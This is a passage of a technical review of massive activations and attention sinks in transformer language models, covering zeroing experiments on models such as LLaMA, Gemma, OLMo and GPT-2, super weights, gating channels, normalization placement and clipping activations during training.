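| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 123 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 11.67 |
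| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 14.35 |

Without the token, the first three models have no massive activations, but this may not be why they predict poorly. Zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-2-9B raises its perplexity by only 11%, while leaving out the token raises it 19-fold. Either the model depends on the token in some other way, or later layers restore what the team zeroed.

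The Gemma 3 models still have massive activations without the token, though much smaller ones. Gemma-3-4B's perplexity is 8.47 without the token and rises to 267 when the team also zeroes the remaining massive activations.

In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations also occur at ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". The rule that they occur only at the first token and punctuation therefore doesn't hold for every model family.

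### Why OLMo 2 has none

OLMo is a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Zeroing the massive activations in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 7.14 to 15,550, but its successor OLMo-2-7B has none to remove. One difference between the two generations is the position of the normalization layers. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers moved them from the input of each block to its output to make training more stable:

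$$\text{before: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{Norm}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{OLMo 2: } x \leftarrow x + \text{Norm}(F(x))$$

They also normalized the queries and keys inside attention. The new order limits what a block can add in one step, since no coordinate of an RMSNorm output can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times its gain. Each block also reads the residual stream without first dividing it by its overall size, so a huge value no longer shrinks the token's other coordinates to almost nothing. Massive activations would therefore be both harder to create and less useful to the model.

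OLMo 2 differs from its predecessor in more than normalization, so comparing the two doesn't isolate normalization's effect. In a controlled experiment in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that were identical except for normalization. The largest activation was 3,818 with ordinary pre-norm. Adding normalization at each block's output reduced it to 520. Keeping that change and replacing the input normalization with normalization of only the queries and keys reduced it to 92.

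Normalizing a block's output doesn't guarantee small activations, because the learned gains can make them large again. Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, yet its activations exceed the largest number fp16 can store, about 65,500, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32-bit precision.

### Removing the values inside the feed-forward network

Raman and colleagues divide massive activations into "true" ones, which a block has just produced, and "fake" ones, which the residual stream carries from an earlier layer. Most are fake, and the researchers report that eliminating the fake ones has no measurable effect on accuracy, which seems to contradict the LLaMA-2 experiments.

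The team measured perplexity after stopping these values at their source, either at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ or one step later, at the feed-forward network's output. They did not run the same test with the values deleted from the middle layers. Removing the residual connections from every layer made the massive activations in the middle layers disappear, but they report no perplexity for that version. The table shows perplexity on C4 when the values are stopped at their source.

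| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ | Set to zero at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.79 | 14.77 | 21,951 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 9.05 | 10.26 | 1.3 million |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.41 | 6.50 | 7,128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.77 | 13.02 | 67,518 |
| GPT-2 | 19.46 | 19.57 | 19.93 |

The last column agrees with the earlier experiments, which zeroed the values just after the feed-forward output joins the residual stream. The LLaMA and Qwen models collapse, and GPT-2 is again almost unaffected. Zeroing the values at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ does far less harm, though it still raises perplexity by 37% in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

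A feed-forward network affects the rest of the model only through its output. If zeroing at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ removed as much from that output as zeroing the output directly, the two perplexities would be equally bad. They differ, so zeroing at the input must leave in the residual stream some of what zeroing the output removes.

For one text in the paper's appendix, the largest value at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ in layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-3B was −499, and the next largest was −37. Setting the −499 to zero shrank the two largest values in the network's output by 93%, from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22, and the ratio of their magnitudes stayed at 1.08. The paper doesn't give the positions of the remaining values, but the matching ratio suggests that they belong to the same two coordinates of the same token.

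If so, RMSNorm would undo most of the reduction. Each token's representation has 3,072 coordinates in this model. If we assume the token's other coordinates have a root mean square of 0.3, RMSNorm scales the original pair to magnitudes of about 41 and 38 before the gain, and the reduced pair to about 36 and 34. The next block would receive nearly the same pattern as before, whereas zeroing the output removes it entirely.

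On this reading, the results don't conflict. Zeroing one number inside the feed-forward network shrinks the massive activations below the threshold of 100, so they no longer count as massive, but the model still receives their direction. The effect resembles capping the residual stream more than removing the activations. The result is some of the best available evidence that a LLaMA model can tolerate a large reduction in these values, though the detailed measurements come from a single text and layer.

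### Changing three coordinates at every layer

Li tested a much stronger intervention than Owen and colleagues did. Li set three coordinates to zero or to their layer median before and after every layer, so later layers could not rebuild the values. In Llama-3-8B, two of the three coordinates, 788 and 1384, are also where Raman and colleagues found the massive activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

GPT-2 tolerates losing its massive activations once, but not losing those coordinates at every layer. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the activations once, perplexity rose from 30.42 to 30.57. Li's intervention at every layer raised the cross-entropy loss from 3.8 to 8.3, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 45 to about 4,000. The comparison is approximate because Li also changed the coordinates on all the other tokens.

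Only Llama-3-8B lost its attention sink, while GPT-2 and Pythia-410M kept theirs. In texts of 128 tokens, the average entropy of Llama's attention rose from 1.37, equivalent to attention spread equally over about 4 tokens, to 3.84, equivalent to about 47.

Li attributes the difference to architecture, arguing that models with RMSNorm and fully rotary position encoding (which rotates every coordinate of the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position) create the sink through a few coordinates, while models with LayerNorm create it elsewhere. But Llama-3-8B is also about 20 times larger than Pythia-410M and over 60 times larger than GPT-2, and the models had different training data, so comparing one RMSNorm model with two LayerNorm models can't show which difference matters.

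GPT-2's sink isn't entirely independent of its massive activations either. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it to a learned bias $b_Q$ that the model adds to every query. Token $i$'s attention score for token $j$, before scaling, is then

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot k_j + b_Q\cdot k_j$$

where $x$ is a token's input to the attention block and $k_j$ is token $j$'s key. The last term doesn't depend on the token that is paying attention, so a token with a large $b_Q\cdot k_j$ attracts attention from everywhere. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, and the first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. They occur at exactly the coordinates that contribute most to this term.

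The team changed one part of the mechanism at a time and measured the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11, using 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Key weights for three massive coordinates set to zero | 36.7% |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 56.3% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
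| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 56.1% |

The massive coordinates account for about a third of the sink in this test, whereas Li's intervention left it intact. Normalization could explain the difference. When Li zeroed the coordinates in the residual stream, LayerNorm's divisor shrank, so the first token's other coordinates grew. If these other coordinates also point the token's key toward the query bias, their growth could make up for the loss. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed only the key weights, so the divisor stayed the same and the other coordinates did not grow.

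This mechanism can't be universal, because LLaMA models have sinks without a query bias or learned position vectors, and other models lack other parts of the mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce attention sinks in different ways, so a method that safely removes the sink from one model may fail in another.

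## The layers and weights that produce massive activations

In most of the models studied so far, one early feed-forward network produces the massive activations, mostly through a few of its weights. Their origin matters because whether a model still works without them depends partly on where they are removed.

### From the second layer to the last in LLaMA-2-7B

The thousands of numbers in a feed-forward network's expanded vector are called neurons. Neuron $j$ uses row $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and row $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ to compute its value, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ determines which coordinates of the residual stream that value changes. An and colleagues followed the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B through these matrices:

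1. In the second layer, unusually large weights in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ give a few neurons extreme responses to the first token. SiLU and the multiplication that follows raise these to as much as a thousand times the average.
2. Unusually large weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ send the result mostly to coordinates 1415 and 2533.
3. The residual stream carries the two values forward.
4. In the third layer's attention block, the queries and keys of these tokens line up in dimensions 58 and 122, which produces large dot products and therefore an attention sink.
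5. The last layers add values of the opposite sign until the outliers are gone. The sinks weaken too, and some heads in the final layer have none.

The outlying weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ always matched the neurons with extreme values and the coordinates with massive activations. About 95% of the activation outliers in the residual stream were on tokens that also received extreme amounts of attention.

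The outlying weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ are in the second layer and the last two. This matches the earlier finding that outliers inside the feed-forward networks occur only near the ends of the model, while those in the residual stream persist through the middle. The middle layers therefore carry forward the massive activations that the second layer wrote, rather than producing their own. This is why zeroing four activations once, right after the second layer, ruined the model.

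An and colleagues describe the cancellation at the end as gradual, but *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sudden decay. It attributes the decay to negative eigenvalues, which make the layer turn the outlier's direction into a negative multiple of itself. Adding that multiple to the residual stream cancels the outlier. The paper also finds that the first token and later tokens acquire their large values in different ways, so what is traced for the first token may not apply to a later token such as a full stop.

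### A single layer where the values emerge

Shi and colleagues report that massive activations emerge in a single layer in models of several families and sizes. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, this is layer 7. The model has no start-of-text token, so a fixed embedding can't be the source of the large values at the first position.

In layer 7, the first token already differs from the others after the RMSNorm that precedes the feed-forward network. This may seem odd, since RMSNorm gives all tokens the same overall size. But it then multiplies each coordinate by its gain:

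$$\lVert \text{RMSNorm}(x)\rVert^2=\sum_i \gamma_i^2\,\hat x_i^2,\qquad \sum_i \hat x_i^2\approx d$$

Here $\hat x$ is the vector after division and before the gain. A token's output vector can be longer than the others only if more of the squared length of its $\hat x$ is in coordinates with large gains. Shi and colleagues found this for the first token in layer 7, while in earlier layers RMSNorm had treated all tokens about equally.

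The feed-forward network then concentrates the vector further. The team measured this with

$$C_t=\sum_i\left(\frac{h_{t,i}^2}{\sum_j h_{t,j}^2}\right)^2$$

which is $1/d$ if all coordinates are equally large and 1 if a single coordinate holds everything. The gap between the first token and the rest peaked in layer 7 for all three matrices. From tests of the two components, the team concluded that the feed-forward network is the main source and that the normalization before it regulates the scale.

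The single layer is not universal. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, as described earlier, build up their massive activations in more than one stage.

### A single channel that switches them on

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the source further, to one coordinate of the feed-forward network's input. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, coordinate 894 of the first token was 8.8 at the input to the second layer's feed-forward network, and the token's other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens, whose coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1, developed no massive activations.

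To test whether coordinate 894 triggers massive activations, the team replaced the whole input with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution and swapped the largest one into that coordinate. This produced massive activations, but putting the same number in coordinate 0 or 1742 instead did not.

The explanation follows from the formula for a gated network. Write the input as $h(x)=x\,e_i+\bar h$, where $x$ is the value of coordinate $i$, $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 at that coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and $\bar h$ holds the other coordinates. For large $x$, each neuron's input from $W_{\text{gate}}$ and its input from $W_{\text{up}}$ both grow in proportion to $x$. SiLU keeps the first if it is positive and reduces it to almost nothing if it is negative. The product of the two therefore grows with $x^2$:

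$$\text{FFN}(h(x))=x^2\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\omega_j+o(x^2)$$

$$\alpha_j=\begin{cases}W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}>0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ scaled to length 1, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$. For large negative $x$, the same argument applies to the neurons with negative gate weights.

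Mao and colleagues computed these coefficients for all 2,048 input coordinates of the layer. For coordinate 894, neuron 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$, and no other coordinate is as concentrated. The output is then almost exactly column 1417 of $W_{\text{down}}$ multiplied by a number proportional to $x^2$. That column has a few very large entries, so the output does too.

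*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* had given a related account, describing each output coordinate as a quadratic function of the whole input. It assumed that SiLU leaves the relevant values nearly unchanged. This was approximately true of only one of Mao and colleagues' six models, LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU shrank the vector to 16% of its length.

The table lists the gating coordinate in each model and the direction in which it triggers massive activations. Layers are numbered from 1, coordinates and neurons from 0.

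| Model | Layer | Gating coordinate | Direction | Dominant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |

Where several neurons dominate, their columns in $W_{\text{down}}$ have nearly the same shape. This could explain why Raman and colleagues did little harm to LLaMA-3.1-8B when they zeroed the massive values at the input to $W_{\text{down}}$. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a fine-tuned version of that model, has two dominant neurons. If one is zeroed, the other can still add a smaller copy of the same pattern, which RMSNorm then enlarges.

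Mao and colleagues also overwrote the gating coordinate, coordinate 894 of the first token at the input to the second layer's feed-forward network, while LLaMA-3.2-1B processed ten ordinary sentences. They measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer. Normally the coordinate is 8.8 and the first token gets 89% of the attention. When they set it to −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share fell to about 46%. Some of that share is unavoidable because the first token can attend only to itself. The first token would still get 29% in a ten-token sentence if attention were spread evenly.

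However, the share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, so setting the coordinate to 0, or to the 0.8 of an ordinary token, did not remove the sink. The formula for a neuron's gate input, $x\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}+b$, where $b$ comes from the other coordinates, may explain why. If $b$ is positive for the first token, the neuron stays on until $x$ is negative enough to outweigh it. If this explanation is right, a very negative value can switch the sink off, but a large positive one isn't needed to keep it on. The team ran this test on only one model.

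### One decisive weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, had already shown that a single weight in such a network can be decisive. To find such a weight, they ran one text through the model and looked for spikes in the input and output of $W_{\text{down}}$. The candidate is the weight that connects neuron $k$, where the input spikes, to coordinate $r$, where the output spikes. They then removed that weight and repeated the search until the massive activation was largely gone.

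The method found one weight in the original LLaMA-7B, in the third layer. The table compares the effect of zeroing it with the effect of zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights.

| LLaMA-7B | Mean accuracy, seven tasks | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
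| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

Some of the 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so size doesn't explain the difference. Removing the super weight also made the model more likely to predict common tokens. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Puccetti and colleagues saw a similar shift in BERT after disabling its outlier dimensions.

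In the last row, restoring the massive activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy and left perplexity in the hundreds, so losing that activation explains only part of the damage. Even this recovery may be overstated, because two of the seven restored scores equal the original model's to two decimals, which could be a copying error. The super weight affects its coordinate on every token, so some of the damage probably comes from tokens whose values the team did not restore.

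Removing the weight shrank the massive activation by only 75%. The weight feeds a single coordinate, so if LLaMA-7B has more than one massive coordinate, as LLaMA-2-7B does, removing it changes the proportions between them. RMSNorm cannot restore those proportions, though it would largely undo a cut of this size if all of a token's massive coordinates shrank by the same factor.

Yu and colleagues also list super weights for other models. Most have no more than three, but Phi-3-mini has six. In LLaMA-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890, one of Mao and colleagues' dominant neurons, to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates in An and colleagues' trace. OLMo-7B has four super weights in four different layers, all feeding coordinate 269.

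The team used the result for quantization by keeping the super weight in high precision and clipping the other outlying weights (not activations). This let them use much larger groups of weights with a shared scale. Methods that approximate a whole matrix are more likely to lose the super weight. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, approximated the LLaMA-2-7B matrix by its strongest components and needed at least 1,500 of the 4,096 to recover the super weight.

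### The 2026 replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the pruning test on ten models. For five of them, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
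| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

ARC-Easy questions have four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25%. All five models lost the ability to predict text, but OLMo-7B could still answer many of the multiple-choice questions.

In the other five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), the team zeroed the two largest weights instead. This had little effect, changing perplexity by at most 0.04 and ARC-Easy accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are even larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 versus 0.83).

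Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not apply to all language models, but their results support the narrower conclusion that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. The two groups used different search methods as well as different models. Mao and colleagues did find one dominant neuron in Llama-3.2-1B and three in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and zeroing the weights that connect those neurons to the massive coordinates would be a fairer test.

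The super weights do not depend on the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 Wikipedia samples. When the team fine-tuned only the 4,096 weights it ranked as most important and froze the rest, OLMo-1B fell to chance on ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning 4,096 random weights in the same matrices instead raised its accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%. The team ranked the weights by magnitude here too, so most of those top 4,096 are probably not super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense.

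### Massive weights

*House of Cards* instead studies the weights going into the neurons of the same layer. It feeds the model the start-of-text token, finds the neurons with the largest values in the layer where massive activations appear, and calls their rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ massive weights. In Llama-3-8B, the top five neurons have 40,960 such weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

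The researchers zeroed either these five neurons' rows or all the other rows in the same two matrices. The table gives the average accuracy on five tasks, with WikiText perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Top five zeroed | All others zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 73.0% (5.75) | 39.4% (105) | 71.0% (10.15) |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 80.1% (2.68) | 38.9% (11,136) | 59.4% (3.47) |
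| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 81.3% (1.41) | 38.1% (1,786) | 76.4% (2.47) |

Five neurons in one layer matter more than the thousands of others in that layer combined. The paper infers that pretraining concentrates on these weights. A simpler reading is that a deep model can function without most of one layer's feed-forward network but needs the massive activations that this layer produces.

Removing five neurons may leave little of the pattern for RMSNorm to enlarge. This could be why C4 perplexity in Llama-3-8B rose from 9.94 to 133, far more than it did after Raman and colleagues' milder intervention.

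Mistral-7B also failed when the researchers zeroed five neurons. Mixtral-8x7B has eight feed-forward networks ("experts") per layer and uses two for each token. It got considerably worse with 50 neurons zeroed but did not collapse. In the layer that creates its massive activations, Mixtral sends the start-of-text token almost entirely to one expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in many open mixture-of-experts models.

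Gemma 2 was the exception. Zeroing both matrices in the chosen layer, which switches off its feed-forward network, caused no noticeable loss. Yet when Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations in the residual stream, Gemma-2-2B's perplexity rose from 8 to 102. The model's largest activation keeps growing with depth, so other layers can probably make up for what the chosen layer no longer adds.

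Fine-tuning can reduce a model's dependence on its massive weights. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off these weights, 80% of the time at first and gradually less often. Zeroing the top three neurons then lowered average accuracy only from 76.4% to 72.7%. After the same fine-tuning without the random switching-off, it fell from 76.1% to 40.3%. Switching off the weights helped much less with a different fine-tuning method, where accuracy after zeroing was 47.7%, compared with 40.4% without it.

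### How the values form during pretraining

Massive activations develop during training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked them across saved checkpoints of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer. By the end of training, this ratio was 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

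In the middle layers, the ratio was still rising slowly when training ended, after 143,000 steps. In the first few and last few layers, it peaked within about 60,000 steps and then fell. One formula fits both patterns:

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t)+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0$$

In this formula, $t$ is the training step, and the other letters are constants that the team fitted separately for each layer ($\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are not the gain and weight decay). With $\lambda=0$ the curve only rises, and with a larger $\lambda$ it peaks and then declines. The formula explained 98.4% of the variation on average over 188 layers, but it does not show what causes the curve's shape.

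The ratio of the largest activation to the median can also rise while the largest activation shrinks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) saw this in a 51-million-parameter model of their own in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. In one layer, the largest activation peaked around step 20,000 and then declined, but the median fell faster, so the ratio kept growing.

Their study also shows that chance determines which coordinates become largest. Three Pythia-410M models that differ only in their random seed have their largest values at coordinates 357, 130 and 966; at 110, 345 and 27; and at 424, 584 and 216. In the first of these models, the top three coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000 and remained so. The other large coordinates then faded, and between steps 16,000 and 143,000 the top three's share of the token's squared length grew from 55% to 99%.

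The three winners can substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. This larger drop is still small, which fits Li's finding that Pythia-410M keeps its sink when three coordinates are set to zero.

Weight decay appears to limit the size of the values. McClendon and colleagues continued training the small model from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate.

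They explain the peak as a balance. Let $w$ be the weights that write a coordinate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The AdamW optimizer, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, changes them by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta(\tilde g+\lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde g$ the scaled gradient. The weights grow as long as the push from $\tilde g$, relative to their size, exceeds $\lambda$. If the push weakens in proportion to $1/m$ as the activation's magnitude $m$ grows, the relative push falls as $1/m^2$. The two sides then balance when $m$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times the weight decay should halve the peak. The measured exponents were between −0.51 and −0.57. This is not an independent confirmation, however, because the team chose the $1/m$ rule to match them.

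The balance doesn't explain the later decline, because in the small model the writing weights kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation they produced fell. Still, the effect of weight decay on the peak fits Ahmadian and colleagues' result that stronger weight decay makes models easier to quantize.

### Spikes before full attention

Some newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, use ordinary softmax attention in only some of their layers. The others use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens:

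$$S_t=F_t S_{t-1}+k_t^\top v_t,\qquad y_t=q_tS_tW_O$$

Here $S_t$ is the summary after token $t$, $F_t$ controls how much of the old summary remains, and $W_O$ is the output matrix. These layers have no weights that must add up to 1, so there is no leftover attention to assign to a sink.

If massive activations exist to serve softmax attention, a hybrid model should produce them only where it uses softmax attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) largely found this pattern in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. They tested five types of linear attention in models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, where one layer in every twelve used full softmax attention. Within each stretch of linear layers, the sink token's largest activation peaked in the layer just before full attention in at least 99.4% of cases.

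The activations also stay larger between spikes when more layers use full attention. In 1.3-billion-parameter models with Gated DeltaNet, one of the five types, the activations between two spikes averaged 18% of the spike's height when every twelfth layer used full attention, and 78% when every third layer did. In an ordinary transformer, every layer uses full attention, and the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in LLaMA-2-7B. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

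Su and colleagues also trained models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position. The spike moved with that layer, which is strong evidence that full attention causes the spike. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, they traced the outlier through three stages at a fixed coordinate. Layer 11 wrote the outlier, its token became the sink in layer 12's full attention, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value. In LLaMA-2-7B, the same three stages are spread over 30 layers.

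The team tested whether six Gated DeltaNet models need the spikes by setting the first token's four largest coordinates to zero at the input to every full-attention layer. They also tried the reverse of clipping by keeping the selected coordinates at least as large between full-attention layers as at the preceding spike, using values from an unmodified first run. The scores are averages over the six models.

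| | Unchanged | Spikes set to zero | Spikes extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday reasoning) | 70.13% | 66.78% | 70.10% |
| Finding facts in real documents, four tasks | 35.28% | 19.38% | 37.08% |
| Finding a hidden item in a long text, hardest version | 36.93% | 4.27% | 37.13% |
| Average of ten tasks | 51.63% | 29.43% | 52.43% |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 11.63 | 20.10 | 11.62 |

Zeroing the spikes reduces performance most on tasks that require looking something up in the text, which is the main function of the full-attention layers in these models. Perplexity rises by 73%, far less than in LLaMA-2. In two of the models, zeroing four random coordinates instead makes little difference.

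In those two models, Su and colleagues also zeroed the spikes while holding RMSNorm's divisor at its original value, a control that most zeroing experiments lack. The fixed divisor kept the token's other coordinates from growing. Accuracy still fell substantially, so in these models, at least, the damage comes largely from the missing values and not only from the changed divisor.

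## Clipping activations while a model is being trained

As with BERT's two outlier dimensions, a collapse after clipping a finished model may only show that its weights can't adjust. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* adds that such interventions often change both the size and the direction of a token's vector, which makes the cause hard to isolate. If activations are capped from the first training step, every weight can adapt to the cap. Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group ran this test for *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*.

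### Capping the residual stream

The team trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, some with ordinary attention and some with gated attention, and clipped the residual stream throughout training. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which can reduce the output without an attention sink. The table shows the final loss.

| Cap on the residual stream | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
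|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970, with frequent loss spikes | 1.958 |
| 100 | diverged | – |
| 10 | diverged | 1.960 |

Without a cap, the largest activation in the ordinary model is close to 6,000. Capping activations at 1,000 raises the loss by 0.006, which corresponds to 0.6% higher perplexity, and makes training less smooth. Training with a cap of 100 or 10 does not produce a usable model.

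With activations capped at 10, the gated model still ends with a lower loss than the ordinary model without a cap. Values in the thousands are therefore not necessary for a good language model of this size, although they seem to be necessary for training the ordinary architecture with this recipe. A different random seed might explain the differences of 0.001 and 0.003 in the last column, but not the difference between training and diverging.

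Clipping activations during training helps distinguish whether the architecture needs outliers or a model's weights have only come to rely on them, which clipping a finished model can't do. However, a run may diverge because no good set of weights exists under the cap or because the optimizer fails to reach one, and the divergence alone doesn't show which. These runs also don't predict how a finished model such as LLaMA-2-7B would respond to a cap of 1,000, since its weights would have no chance to adapt.

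### How an outlier can rescale the other values

Qiu and colleagues explain the results with a hypothesis they call outlier-driven rescaling. One very large component enlarges the divisor in softmax or RMSNorm, which makes all the others smaller. A model that can control the size of its outlier can therefore control the size of the other components.

In attention, the outlier is the high score of the sink token, which turns down the contribution of all the other tokens together.

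In RMSNorm, the outlier is a coordinate of the residual stream. Let $r$ be the absolute value of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, and suppose the outlier's gain is at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the largest gain. The team proves that

$$\text{RMS}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(x)\big)\le \max_i|\gamma_i|\,\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

As the outlier grows, $r$ approaches 1 and the limit on the size of the output falls toward $\epsilon$ times the largest gain.

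For example, the vector (1, −2, 2, 4) has length $\sqrt{1+4+4+16}=5$, so $r=4/5$ and the bound is $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$. Dividing the vector by its root mean square of 2.5 gives (0.4, −0.8, 0.8, 1.6). Applying gains of 1 to the first three coordinates and 0.006 to the last reduces the last coordinate to about 0.01, and the output has a root mean square of 0.6, which matches the bound. The table shows the results for other values of the last coordinate.

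| Last coordinate | $r$ | Output | Size of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.67, −1.33, 1.33, 0) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | (0.40, −0.80, 0.80, 0.01) | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.997 | (0.05, −0.10, 0.10, 0.01) | 0.075 |

The output equals the bound here because the three ordinary gains are the same. With unequal gains, the output would usually be smaller than the bound. Clipping the 40 to 4 makes the output eight times larger, even though the clipped coordinate contributes almost nothing to it.

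The gain of 0.006 in this example is realistic. The team found gains of about that size for outlier dimensions, while the average gain is about 1. In a 24-billion-parameter model, the persistent outlier was in coordinate 304, where the gain was far from 1 in every layer and as low as 0.004. That model has 2,048 coordinates per token, so no coordinate can exceed about 45 after the division, and a gain of 0.004 reduces even 45 to 0.18. The model produces a huge value, uses it in the divisor, and then shrinks it to almost nothing, which is hard to explain if the value carries information that the next block needs.

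Not all other models follow this pattern. In BERT's last layers, the gain shrinks the outlier at coordinate 381 but enlarges the one at 308.

The hypothesis also fits the order of the results in the first table. The 2-billion-parameter models have 2,048 coordinates too. If the ordinary ones have a root mean square of 1, a single outlier of 6,000 makes them about 133 times smaller after RMSNorm. The factor falls to 22 for an outlier of 1,000, 2.4 for one of 100, and 1.02 for one of 10. This arithmetic is not in the paper, and a capped model could get around the limit by putting 100 in twenty coordinates instead of one, which would restore a factor of about 10, or by shrinking its ordinary values, since RMSNorm responds only to ratios. The models that diverged evidently didn't learn to do either in time.

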